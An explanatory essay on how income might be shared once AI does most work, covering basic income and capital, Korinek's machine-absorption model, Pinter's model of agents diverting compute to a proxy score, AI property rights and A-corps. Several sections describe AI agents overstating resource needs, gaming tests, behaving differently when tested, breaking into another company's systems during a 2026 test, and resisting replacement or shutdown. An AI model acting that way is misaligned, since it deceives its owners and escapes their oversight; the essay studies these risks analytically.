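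Even then, tokens would be a poor basis for a tax. Wossnig reports several objections that Dave Friedman raised in reply to Cuban. Developers decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the number without doing less work. The price of a token has also been falling about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed charge equal to a tenth of today's price would be 20 times the price a year later. A tax on a percentage of revenue would avoid both problems, but it would still raise less if software's share of income fell. A tax that only domestic developers pay would also encourage customers to buy from foreign ones.

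### Basic income or basic capital?

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Its effect on inequality depends largely on how it is funded. The payment also has to grow with the economy. If the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, it is 16 times as large after 20 years, and a fixed payment that began at 15 per cent of income falls to less than 1 per cent. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying the payment to capital income and funding it with taxes on capital. They warn that capital owners would lobby for the payment to grow more slowly.

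Universal basic capital instead gives people a claim on the machines. In one version, by Garman, large firms hand over part of their stock-market value to a public fund in which every citizen holds an equal share. Payments then rise with capital income without a yearly political decision. Growiec and colleagues insist that people not be able to sell their shares, because some would sell when short of money and leave their children with nothing.

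Either policy would have to be very large. If nearly all income comes from capital and everyone gets an equal part of some fraction of it, the Gini coefficient falls by that fraction. Suppose it would otherwise be 0.9, roughly the figure for American share ownership. A fund with 30 per cent of all capital would lower it to 0.63, as high as the highest figure recorded in South Africa. To lower it to the present American figure of 0.42, the fund would need about 53 per cent of all capital. A 53 per cent tax on capital income, with the revenue paid out equally, would have the same effect on incomes if it did not change how much people invested.

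The two policies differ more in their effect on ownership. In another of Wossnig's simulations, an income tax that pays for a basic income barely reduces inequality of wealth, from 0.63 to 0.58, while a wealth tax of 2 per cent reduces it to 0.15. The simulation makes the wealth tax look better than it would in practice, because the government takes shares at their book value and never has to find a buyer. The government also ends up owning much of the economy. Trammell and Patel want citizens to hold the capital because ownership gives them power. They argue that if only equal incomes mattered, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds.

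Basic capital has an advantage over taxes because a single transfer of existing shares does not reduce the return on new investment, as long as investors believe the government will not do it again. But a fund that never received more shares would probably own a shrinking part of the economy, because young firms account for much of the economy's growth and often take business from older ones. Garman would base firms' contributions on their sales within the country, so that moving a data centre abroad would not reduce what its owner owes.

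*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues that Growiec and his co-authors discuss, proposes instead that companies be required to bid for permits to build robots or computing capacity, with the proceeds going to citizens. The permits would be harder to evade than a tax because companies would pay before they build, but ownership would stay concentrated.

Choosing which shares a fund should hold is also hard. Some proposals for basic capital specifically name AI developers, but Trammell and Patel note that most of the profit from a new technology has usually gone to the owners of whatever complements it. The railways, for instance, did more for the people who shipped goods on them than for their shareholders. If Growiec and his co-authors are right that hardware will earn nearly all income, citizens with shares in a software company could receive very little.

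A safer fund would own the same fraction of every firm, including private firms and future ones. It would be large enough to pay for expert advice that small savers can't afford. But requiring founders to give the public 30 per cent of a new company would discourage them from starting it, just as a 30 per cent tax on its profits would. The more a fund protects citizens against holding the wrong shares, the more it discourages investment, as a capital tax does.

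## How could output go to AI systems that own nothing?

A tax or a public fund can share out only the income that reaches people. Some output goes to AI systems instead, even if they own nothing, because they use up electricity, chips and repairs. Owners normally want this, just as a farmer wants the tractor to have fuel. But AI systems could also use up more than benefits any person, either because nobody stops them from multiplying or because AI agents use resources in ways their owners never approved.

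### People and machines in the same accounts

Korinek treats people and machines alike in the framework behind the absorption share, and divides all output between them. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", he told the Darden School of Business.

A population of machines that grows whenever it gets more resources behaves as if it prefers to have more. The amount of output counted as going to the machines is the same whether or not they actually have that preference.

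Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, applied this division to the US national accounts for 2018. He counted consumption (68 per cent of GDP) as human absorption, investment (18 per cent) as machine absorption, and government spending (17 per cent) as shared. The total exceeds 100 per cent because the US imported more than it exported. The 18 per cent includes new houses, so it is not a measure of the AI share. Korinek also warns that it misses most of what AI systems absorb, because firms record much of that as running costs instead of investment.

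### How far can machines expand before people lose?

Factories can build more machines, but nobody can build more land, and energy may be limited too. Korinek's absorption frontier shows every combination of people and machines that a fixed amount of such a resource can support indefinitely. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives a simple example, in which output is

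Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1 − α)

T is the amount of land, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m measure how much work each person and each machine does. In a competitive market, landowners receive a fraction α of income.

For example, suppose there are 100 units of land and α is one half. A machine does four times as much work as a person, and each person and each machine needs 1 unit of output a year to keep going. There are as many people as the remaining output can support.

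| | Output | Machines absorb | Machines earn | People absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Best point for people | 200 | 67 | 67 | 133 |
| Further expansion | 300 | 200 | 133 | 100 |
| Machines only | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0 |

Each of the first 67 machines adds more to output than it absorbs, so people gain. Each machine after that still raises output but absorbs more than it adds, so the amount left for people falls. With 200 machines, one more adds about 0.67 to output and absorbs 1. By then the economy produces three times as much as it did with no machines, but people absorb only the same amount as before.

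In this example, people would do best without any machines if each one did no more than twice a person's work for the same upkeep. The land is already in use, so any extra worker adds only half as much as the average one.

The economy in the last row has no people in it and still functions. Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines, by the machines and for the machines is possible". Machines can supply all the demand, because a chip factory can buy robots, a robot factory can buy chips, and both can buy electricity. This answers the common objection that somebody has to buy the products.

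At the best point for people, resources go to the same places whether or not people own the machines. The machines absorb exactly what they earn, and people receive 33 in wages and all 100 of the rent on land. Korinek points out that, legally, this is consistent either with people owning everything, including the machines, or with the machines being "emancipated but broke".

With 200 machines, however, the machines absorb 200 and earn only 133. The other 67 comes out of the rent on land. People who owned all the land and wanted to consume as much as possible would not choose this. If it happens, the machines must have a legal claim to some of the rent, the owners must want something other than consumption, or the owners must have lost some effective control.

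### The race for land and energy

If the machines in the example become ten times as productive, the most that people can absorb rises from 133 to about 1,026. Only 26 of that is wages, and the rest is land rent. A person without land would earn a fortieth of what she needs to live.

Korinek shows that if machines keep improving, wages and the human population both fall toward zero unless at least one of three conditions holds. The first is that people keep all the rent on scarce resources, which he describes as machines having no property rights. The second is that machines have no use for the land and energy that go into people's food and housing. The third is that machines depend on some product that only human labour can make, the kind of bottleneck that protects wages in the growth models discussed earlier.

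Korinek and the Nobel-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz consider what happens if none of these conditions holds. According to the Darden School of Business, they imagine either that the richest people enhance themselves until they are practically a separate species, or that superintelligent machines act independently of humans. Ordinary people lose in both cases, because the more productive side commands a growing share of scarce resources. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would outrun the food supply. In this version, people run short because the number of machines grows.

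Data centres can start competing with people for resources while people still own everything. A company that bids for a power station's electricity to run its data centre raises the price for everybody nearby. As long as the company's owners get the proceeds, this is a conflict between rich and poor people, and the remedies for unequal ownership apply. It becomes a conflict between people and machines only if the extra output never reaches any person.

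Korinek lists three policies for the long run:

1. Governments could pay everyone a subsistence income. It would have to keep pace with the price of land and energy, although better technology might also reduce what a person needs.
2. They could create a "human reservation" by giving people restricted property rights in scarce resources. The restriction could be a ban on selling. Someone with a field that grows 1,000 dollars' worth of wheat a year might gladly sell it to a data centre for 100,000 dollars and later be unable to afford bread.
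3. They could steer technical progress, for example towards machines that need less of what people need.

The reservation seems the most robust of the three policies while the law holds, because a right to a fixed amount of land or electricity can't fall behind prices as a payment in money can. The reservation would lower total output, since a field of wheat produces less than a data centre, but in the table the extra output beyond the best point for people goes to machines anyway. All three policies depend on enforcement, and a ban on selling land would not stop machines from taking it by trickery or force.

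### When does reinvestment stop serving people?

An owner who reinvests gives up consumption now for more of it later. The table suggests that this remains worthwhile only if another machine eventually adds more than it absorbs and a person can at some point take out the gain.

The first requirement is hard to check from a single year's figures. AI currently earns less than 1 per cent of American income and absorbs 2 to 3 per cent of output, so it absorbs more than it earns, like the 200 machines in the example. But so does any young industry. A railway absorbed money for years before it carried a passenger. It would be a warning sign if the AI sector stopped growing quickly and still absorbed more than it earned for decades.

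Two countries in an arms race might build far more machines than would maximise their people's consumption because each fears the other. The surplus machines would still serve a human purpose, though perhaps a foolish one.

As for the second requirement, suppose the owners' capital grows by 15 per cent a year after upkeep. A dollar left invested for 20 years becomes about 16 dollars, so waiting looks wise. It will look just as wise 20 years later, so if the return never falls, the owners may never take anything out. Reinvestment still serves them as long as they could stop it. They can test whether they could by asking for a larger dividend and seeing if it is paid, or if their AI managers always have a convincing reason to postpone it.

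In his January 2018 slides, Korinek suggested that the growing savings of technology companies might be an early sign of AI systems keeping resources for themselves. He noted that these companies use a lot of resources to maintain and improve themselves, while shareholders have little control over them. This seems to be weak evidence, because managers and founders with special voting rights can also keep cash inside a company, as they did long before AI. Similarly, an ordinary explanation for the recent halt in share buybacks at Alphabet and Meta is that their managers expect data centres to be profitable.

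### Agency rents

Korinek suggests that "machine agency rents" could push machines past the best point for people even if people own everything. An agency rent is what an agent gains from a job beyond the pay needed to get the job done. Suppose a builder knows that a repair will cost him 60, while the homeowner knows only that such repairs cost either 60 or 100. If she must have it done, she has to offer 100, and the builder keeps 40.

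Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes AI as moving from tool to adviser to agent to autonomous actor. Unlike a tool, which uses only what its owner supplies, an agent can order resources itself. A coding agent that needs 60 servers could report that it needs 100 and run something else on the other 40. The owner would get her program but pay for all 100 servers, as she would for a harder task.

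It is less clear that smarter agents would collect larger rents. In principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation, the builder gets his 40 because he knows the cost and the owner doesn't. He keeps the same amount whether he is brilliant or just competent, and he would lose most of it if he had to compete with a rival who also knew the cost. On this view, intelligence raises an agent's rent only if it widens the gap between what the agent knows and what the owner knows. It probably does when no person can judge the work, though the owner could use another AI system to narrow the gap.

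Owners of AI also have advantages that employers of people lack. Software does not need a wage. An owner can copy an agent, test it on a thousand jobs whose cost she already knows, and stop using it if it overcharges. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly, which they cannot do with an employee.

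However, economists usually assume that the owner knows what the agent wants, such as money or an easier life, and can write a contract around it. Hadfield and Koh compare the reward in AI training to a contract that can't cover every situation, so with AI agents "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The owner will learn little from the thousand test jobs if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Competing bids won't help much if all the bidders are copies of one model.

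Principal-agent theory gives no general reason to expect AI systems to collect large rents. But its reassuring results depend on independent rivals and on work that somebody can check, and a highly automated economy might have little of either. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which natural selection turns all activity into AI producing AI if owners can't reliably spot machines that copy themselves too fast.

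### Can market prices restrain AI agents?

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks how much computing capacity AI agents across an economy would divert from their firms' work if owners could not control this directly. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements but writes in his own name. In his model, each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity, A. The agent uses part of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest, b, to a task that earns a proxy score. For instance, a coding agent might spend computing power on passing its performance tests instead of making the software work. The owner knows that the agent pursues this score but cannot undo an allocation once the agent has made it.

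The agent chooses b to maximise

m × (profit from A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Here m is the fraction of profit the firm can expect to keep, ψ is the weight on the proxy score, and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion stops adding to the score. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to the score as it would cost in expected profit.

Market prices discourage diversion. If all agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for their engineers to work with, so they want fewer engineers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining hour of useful computing more profitable, so diverting an hour means losing more profit.

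This effect is modest in Pinter's main example. If agents diverted half of all capacity, wages would fall by 13 per cent and the profit from another unit of useful computing would rise by 74 per cent. The profit would rise by 59 per cent even if wages stayed the same, because useful computing would be scarcer within each firm, so the fall in wages accounts only for the difference.

Diverting more capacity also makes a common loss more likely, such as a failure that spreads through systems many firms share. A common loss destroys part of every firm's income, but the agent keeps its proxy score. For example, a coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if the firm loses the revenue tomorrow. So when a loss looks likely, honest work is worth less to the agent, while diversion is worth as much as before.

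Two very different outcomes can then sustain themselves. If agents expect little diversion elsewhere, profits look safe and there is little reason to divert. If they expect a lot of it, profits look doomed and the proxy score is all that is left to gain. Solving Pinter's equations for his main example gives these results:

| | No common risk | Low-diversion equilibrium | High-diversion equilibrium |
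|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 1.4% | 3% | 87% |
| Output before any loss (no diversion = 100) | 99.7 | 99.4 | 66 |
| Chance of a common loss | 0 | 14% | 99% |

The last two columns show two equilibria for the same agents with the same objectives. A third equilibrium lies between them, at 35 per cent, but it is unstable because a small error in agents' expectations grows.

The example is extreme, because a common loss destroys 99 per cent of output and has a 14 per cent chance of happening even in the good outcome. With Pinter's other values, the bad outcome can exist only if diverting 10 per cent of capacity creates at least a 25 per cent chance of losing everything, or a higher chance of a smaller loss. The feedback also disappears if a common loss reduces the proxy score as much as it reduces profit. In this model, then, an economy could get stuck with high diversion only where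 diversion is already close to catastrophic.

The model's reassuring results also depend partly on its assumptions. In the model, firms cannot produce anything without useful AI, so the last unit of it is very valuable and agents never divert everything. The agent also always puts some weight on profit, and prices could not restrain an agent that put no weight on it.

### What owners and governments could do about diversion

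In the basic model, firms tend to install too much AI capacity. Each owner anticipates what her own agent will divert, but ignores that her investment raises wages and the common risk for everyone else. In one of Pinter's examples, people would be best off with 14 per cent less capacity than the market installs.

A tax on AI capacity can help or harm people, depending on which industry is taxed. Suppose the economy makes software and devices, and AI agents divert computing mainly in the software industry. More AI in the device industry makes devices plentiful relative to software, so the price of software rises. Useful work on software then becomes more profitable, and agents in that industry divert less. In Pinter's numerical example, a small tax on capacity in the industry with high diversion makes people better off, while a tax on the other industry makes them worse off.

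Owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests that make success harder to fake. Pinter finds that more checking does not always help, because it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable. But moving a little money from extra capacity to checking makes people better off.

His model also applies to the worry about copies. If one provider's system directs the AI of many firms, it is large enough to affect wages and the common risk. It loses more from a common loss, which discourages diversion, but it also gains from the lower wages that diversion causes. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore increase or reduce diversion.

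To model AI taking over more of the work, Pinter lowers the share of tasks that need people from 65 to 55 per cent while holding AI capacity fixed. Wages fall by 11 per cent, but diversion also falls, from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of capacity, because useful AI work becomes more profitable. This suggests that automation need not increase diversion, although any extra capacity that firms install could cancel the improvement.

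An economy with almost no paid human work is well outside the range of these figures, and wages could no longer restrain anyone in it. In a version of the model where profit grows in proportion to useful computing, each agent diverts a fixed amount however much capacity it has. The diverted share would then shrink towards zero if full automation meant bigger agents, but stay the same if it meant more agents, each with its own proxy task. The AI-held share could therefore depend on how companies divide computing power among their agents.

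### Where Pinter's estimates come from

Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert across an economy, so Pinter asked four AI models, Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, to estimate it. He put the same questions to each model three times. The models estimated how much capacity agents would divert across 10,000 imagined software firms over one year if there were no common risk. Pinter defined a common loss as an event that destroys at least 5 per cent of output. The models also estimated how likely such a loss would be if agents diverted 10 per cent of capacity, and how much income would survive it.

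With the central answers, agents divert between 1 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, and the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. Common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. Each of the twelve cases has only one equilibrium. A second would become possible only if the combined risk (how strongly diversion raises the chance of a loss, multiplied by the fraction of income lost) were about 50 times the highest central answer, with everything else unchanged.

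In the earlier example, AI and the machines it runs earned 85 out of 100. If agents diverted capacity at these rates, the AI-held share would be roughly 1 to 6 per cent of income.

I would not put much weight on these figures. The low diversion comes mostly from the AI models' assumptions, not from the economic model. The answers also depend on which system Pinter asked. Claude and GPT put diversion without common risk at about 1 to 2 per cent, and Gemini and Grok put it at 4 to 6.5 per cent. Pinter could not verify the exact versions of these systems. The estimates also come from AI systems themselves, and a system inclined to divert resources would have a reason to give a low number.

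Two of the 36 scenarios that the AI models supplied are pessimistic, implying chances of a common loss of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter could also produce three equilibria by combining values from within the ranges that one response gave, although no AI model proposed that combination. The exercise is useful because it makes the assumptions explicit, so that measurements can replace them later.

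### What the incidents of 2026 show

Pinter cites a real case from July 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their mandates. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that investigated, reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at working out how the test's scorer worked. The scorer is much like Pinter's proxy score, and the break-in at another company fits his assumption that diversion harms outsiders.

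The incident shows that agents can use computing power in ways their owner did not authorise, and that the owner may not notice right away. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers about a week after the attack ended.

The attack is very weak evidence about the size of the AI-held share. A test of hacking abilities encourages behaviour that an accounting task might not, and one attack isn't enough to estimate what fraction of computing power agents divert on an ordinary day. An agent that cheats on a test wastes some electricity, but it has no use for the rent on land. An economy would move along Korinek's frontier if agents accumulated resources for lasting purposes of their own, and the attack doesn't show that they do.

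### Why it resembles foreign ownership

Growiec and colleagues observe that a country's residents lose the same amount whether a gain goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI. If AI agents divert 5 out of an income of 100, the residents have 95 left to use, the same as if a foreign company had charged them 5 for its software.

Foreign ownership can grow from a small start. In Wossnig's simulation, a foreign AI company that reinvested its markup came to hold most of the host country's capital. AI agents could similarly use diverted computing power to obtain more of it. The amount they controlled could compound for as long as nobody noticed, even if they legally owned none of it.

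Growiec and his co-authors describe a later stage in which AI systems manage the proceeds of their own services. Companies might grant them that authority under competitive pressure, or the systems might take it. If the systems respected human property, two economies would grow side by side, and the human economy's share of the total would shrink toward zero. Inequality among people might fall because the new fortunes would not belong to people, but that would not be good news, as in the earlier case where the richest owner lived abroad. The two economies might then conflict over energy, land and minerals, and AI systems strong enough to ignore human property rights could set people's incomes at any level they chose, including zero.

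A government would find it harder to act on this loss than on profits that go to a foreign company. A foreign company sends invoices, has a home government to negotiate with and probably wants to spend its profits on something people sell. The government can also tax the licence fees paid to the company as they leave the country. Diverted computing power has no invoice to tax, and in the owner's books it looks like any other server bill.

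## What changes if AI systems may own property?

Suppose a country let AI systems hold assets, make contracts and keep what they earn, while only people could vote and pass laws. An agent that had its own use for 40 servers could do paid work and rent them, so it would no longer need to hide them in its owner's bill. If AI agents earned the 5 out of 100 in the earlier example as wages instead of diverting it, their share would show up in bank accounts, and the government could measure and tax it.

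Formal control includes the right to shut AI systems down, and property is of little use to an AI system that somebody else can delete at will. The owners of AI systems would therefore have to give up much of their formal control, and people would exercise the rest through legislation.

### The law as it stands

No country appears to let an AI system own anything in its own name. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) says that under current American law, an AI system has neither rights nor duties. It is the property of the company that made it, which may copy, alter or destroy it. No court would enforce a promise to pay an AI system for a job. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for some robots, mainly to settle who pays for the damage they cause, but the proposal never became law.

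Some American states have ruled out AI ownership of property in advance. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

A ban on personhood for software may matter less than it seems, because a company is already a legal person and software can run one. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American law allows this. In his scheme, somebody founds a limited liability company, signs an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then leaves, so that the company has no human members. The program then controls the company's property without owning any itself.

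It is unclear how well this would work in practice. A Delaware corporation must have human directors, but a Delaware limited liability company need not. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that make decisions through an algorithm, though lawmakers wrote those statutes for groups of people who vote with software. Banks must also identify their customers, which would be awkward for a company that nobody owns or runs. But the certificate that forms a Delaware limited liability company need not name its owners, so outsiders could easily miss that it had none. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, thinks companies run by algorithms would be useful mostly for crime and wants to ban them.

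### Why property might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein want to let AI systems own property to make people safer. Their argument concerns AI systems that have goals people don't share, can take into account what people will do when they plan, and are roughly as capable as people. The argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious.

They begin with a company that discovers its AI system shares only 40 per cent of its goals. The company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system can foresee this, and whatever its goals are, it will not achieve them once it has been replaced. It therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these illustrative payoffs:

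| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

"Attack" here includes anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, such as deleting or retraining an AI system. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 in peace.

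Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A promise not to delete them might help, but it could easily fail. Suppose the promise shifts 1,500 from people to AIs in the case where people exploit AIs and the AIs obey. The AIs then get 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. People get 3,500, which is still more than they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such promise works, because it would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 to keep them obedient. That would leave people with less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave the AIs alone, and the AIs could then gain by attacking. People would also be tempted to break a promise that makes them give up so much.

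Both sides can gain from trade. For example, people might offer an AI system computing power to use for its own goals in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Without a court, whoever delivers first risks getting nothing back, so the deal never happens. With enforceable contracts, a side that cheats loses more than it gains. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the side that was destroyed could not sue, but the gains from small deals can add up until neither side wants to lose future trade.

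Suppose that peaceful trade over the years would be worth another 10,000 to each side. Peace then brings each side 13,000, while a surprise attack still brings 5,000, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so mutual attack remains possible. On these numbers, peace is the better choice as long as each side thinks the chance of being attacked is below 89 per cent. That threshold falls to 50 per cent if trade is worth only 3,000, and if trade is worth less than 2,000, attacking is always better. Rights can therefore help even if nobody could enforce them in a war, because they affect what each side expects the other to do.

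The argument depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a party that is better at everything still gains by leaving some tasks to others. An AI system whose time is worth $1,000 an hour in research should gain by paying a person $100 to inspect a building. But this holds only while machine time is scarce. Once the system can rent another machine for the inspection, the person faces the same ceiling on pay as Restrepo's plumber. As machines multiply, the gain from hiring people becomes a tiny part of what AI systems have at stake.

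People could still sell the use of their land and power stations, but this does less to deter an attack. In the model, a successful attacker takes whatever survives, including the land. Only what an attack would destroy, such as people's work, knowledge and willing cooperation, gives AI systems a reason not to attack.

When a rising power will soon overtake an established one, the established power may also attack while it still can. Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids this conflict because both sides gain from it, but that seems right only while both expect the gains to last. If people expect AI systems to stop needing them, people have a reason to act before that happens. Salib and Goldstein accept that sufficiently powerful systems might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them. Their proposal is best understood as a way to manage the period before then,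 which they expect to be long.

### Companies that people own and AI systems run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a more modest change, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and appear in court. AI systems would run it, but identifiable people would own it.

The proposal starts from the difficulty of identifying which AI system caused a harm. One assistant may launch several copies of itself, consult another company's model and hire cheap, temporary helper systems. Under the proposal, each would need a digital key to act for an A-corp. The managing system would hold the master key and issue limited ones, such as a key for purchases up to 100 dollars. Anything a system did with a valid key would legally count as the A-corp's act. A victim could sue the A-corp and trace it to its owner, who would normally lose no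 more than the amount invested in it.

Arbel and colleagues expect the systems in charge to police one another. Every AI system needs computing power to pursue its goals, so a manager that gave the master key to a system with different goals could lose everything. A-corps that make this mistake would run out of money and disappear. The survivors would behave like single agents with stable goals, so fines could deter them.

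The stable goals that this kind of selection favours may not be the owner's. An A-corp that always finds a reason to reinvest its profits is more likely to survive than one that pays them out. Selection favours it for the same reason it favours the fast-copying machines in the model Hadfield and Koh describe. The owner can wind up the A-corp, but only if she notices the problem in time.

An A-corp does not by itself give AI systems any income, because its owner can take all the profit. Arbel and colleagues suggest that she might choose to pay them a salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. Suppose an A-corp earns 85 when its AI manager gets nothing and 100 when the manager may use 10 as it likes. The owner gains by paying the salary, since she keeps 90 instead of 85. Goldstein and Salib discuss such incentives in a companion paper, *AI Rights for Economic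 Flourishing* (2025). On this reasoning, part of the AI-held share would be an ordinary business expense.

Software does not get tired, so paying an AI manager a salary raises profit only if the manager has goals of its own and would otherwise hold back effort. An owner who could train the manager to pursue her goals instead would have no reason to pay a salary. Owners will therefore do so only if alignment is imperfect and the salary costs less than retraining or replacing the system.

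### What a copyable worker could earn

AI systems might soon become rich if they could keep their wages. A program can work all 8,760 hours in a year, nearly five times as many as a full-time employee works, and it has no children to support.

However, cheap copying would push those wages down. Suppose an AI lawyer charges 100 dollars an hour and the computing costs 2 dollars. Each hour leaves 98 dollars to save, so it is worth running more copies. The copies compete for clients until the fee falls to about 2 dollars, the cost of the computing. Working around the clock gives no copy an advantage, because every copy does it. If there are too few chips to run more copies, the fee stays high, but the copies bid against one another for chips, and the owner of the chips collects the difference.

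A copy in this position could be legally free and still never save anything, a condition Korinek called "emancipated but broke". Income would still go mostly to the owners of hardware and to customers who get cheap legal advice.

AI systems could charge more than their costs if they controlled their own copying. Suppose clients buy 2 per cent fewer hours for every 1 per cent rise in the fee. A group of copies that acted together and had no rivals would then earn most by charging 4 dollars, twice the cost, and could save half of its revenue. Whether copies would act together depends on their goals. A system has reason to hold back for the sake of its copies if it counts their success as its own, but not if it cares only about itself. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first human-level system would in effect be a single actor, because identical copies could share goals and its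 arrival might discourage investment in rivals.

AI systems could also build lasting wealth from a temporary lead. If a million copies of a new model each earned 20 dollars an hour after costs, working around the clock for six months before rivals caught up, they would save about 88 billion dollars. They could spend it on chips and land, and further copying of software would not compete away the income from those assets. The developer would want that money itself. Few investors would pay to train a system that could leave with all its earnings, so a law that freed AI systems would probably have to let developers keep a claim on those earnings, perhaps as a debt.

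Cheap copying answers part of the worry about rich AI systems, but it also weakens the case for giving them property. Salib and Goldstein's argument requires AI systems to gain enough from trade to prefer peace, and fines deter only those who have something to lose. If competition passes nearly all the gains to customers, the systems gain little from trade and have little to lose. A single poor copy can't do much harm. The danger comes mainly from copies that act together, which could also hold out for higher pay and grow rich. The argument for peace through trade therefore works best for these copies, whose wealth people would have most reason to fear.

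### Taxes, redistribution and the vote

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that successful A-corps would pile up resources until AI systems controlled much of the economy. They reply that without A-corps, the income from automation might go to the few companies that own the technology.

That reply depends on A-corps spreading ownership more widely, which nothing in the proposal ensures. The same few companies could own most of the A-corps. People might then face both concentrated human wealth and whatever the AI managers kept for themselves.

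Arbel and colleagues also point out that governments could tax A-corps and pay the money to displaced workers or to everyone. They suggest that these taxes might do less damage than taxes on people, because AI systems may have no use for leisure and so would not work less when taxed. But an AI system could still respond by moving its business to another country, as human owners of capital can, and software is easier to move than a factory.

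The reply also assumes that AI systems have income left to tax after paying for computing. If the government takes 20 per cent of the AI lawyer's 2-dollar fee, the remaining 1.60 no longer covers the computing, so the fee rises to 2.50 and the clients pay the tax. A tax on the wages of competing copies is therefore in effect a sales tax on AI services. To make AI systems themselves pay, the government would have to tax what they earn from a lead over rivals or from property.

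Arbel and colleagues rely on politics to deal with other forms of lost influence. People would still vote, and they could bar AI systems from critical industries or let an A-corp grow only after it had proved trustworthy. They could also require developers to train systems in different ways, so that the systems didn't all have the same goals. One group of AI systems could easily get round a limit on size if it could run a hundred small A-corps. The public register of owners would show if one person owned all of them, but if each had a different owner, it wouldn't show that their AI managers shared a goal.

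Wealthy AI systems might seek political rights as well as property. Salib and Goldstein consider political rights "probably superfluous", but they mean that peace does not require them. Companies, which Salib and Goldstein use as their model, cannot vote, but since a 2010 Supreme Court decision they may spend without limit on political advertising in the United States, as long as they do not coordinate it with a candidate. An A-corp with the same rights could do so too.

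People would have an unusually strong reason to refuse AI systems the vote, because a system that could make a million copies of itself the night before an election would make one vote per person meaningless. People might keep refusing for a long time, but AI systems would then have a strong reason to buy influence instead. Property law alone can't settle whether human votes would keep their power in such an economy.

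The political reply also conflicts with the argument for peace. AI systems have a reason to prefer trade to conflict only if they expect to keep what they earn. But people are safe from being outgrown only if they can change the rules when AI systems become too rich, so AI property must be secure enough to encourage trade without being too hard to take away. Countries manage a similar tension with human investors, who put up with taxes as long as they don't expect confiscation. Voters refrain from taking more partly because they would be poorer if investors stopped investing, and investors stay partly because they need workers and customers. AI systems that didn't need human workers or customers would have much less reason to accept a similar arrangement.

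## Does an initial share of wealth last under competition?

Even if the law protects everyone's property, an owner's share of the economy shrinks whenever other owners' wealth grows faster. Few fortunes have kept their share for long. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that machine intelligence could change this, so that the distribution of resources soon after it arrives might last a very long time.

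### Why a share might start to last

Christiano begins with a model he calls naive, in which this year's resources produce next year's and whoever controls the inputs controls what they produce. If every owner reinvested everything, the economy would grow but the shares would never change, so someone with 1 per cent of the world's resources would have 1 per cent forever. If some owners consume part of their income, their share falls until the most patient owners hold nearly everything, after which the shares hardly change.

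Historically, an initial share of wealth has tended not to last, mainly because the most important resource has been people, and no owner can decide what the next generation will want. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's capital has also received only about 0.3 per cent of the world's output, because most income goes to wages. Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. Owners die, and their heirs and managers have somewhat different goals.

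Machine intelligence could remove most of these obstacles. An owner could choose the aims of new machines directly. If machines do all the work, someone who owns 1 per cent of the capital also owns about 1 per cent of the workforce and earns about 1 per cent of income. An AI manager that shared its owner's aims exactly could run the estate indefinitely.

Whether taxes reduce an initial share of wealth may depend on who can vote. Christiano supposed that machine intelligences might win political representation, in which case voters would want much the same things as owners and would have little reason to redistribute. If only people can vote, they can still use taxes to break up a fortune that lasts too long.

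### Copying a rival's strategy

In 2019 Christiano described the "strategy-stealing assumption" for a world in which people control most resources and AI systems with other aims control the rest. People in this world also have aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what they want. The assumption is that people with the same resources as a rival AI system can do whatever it does to gain long-run influence.

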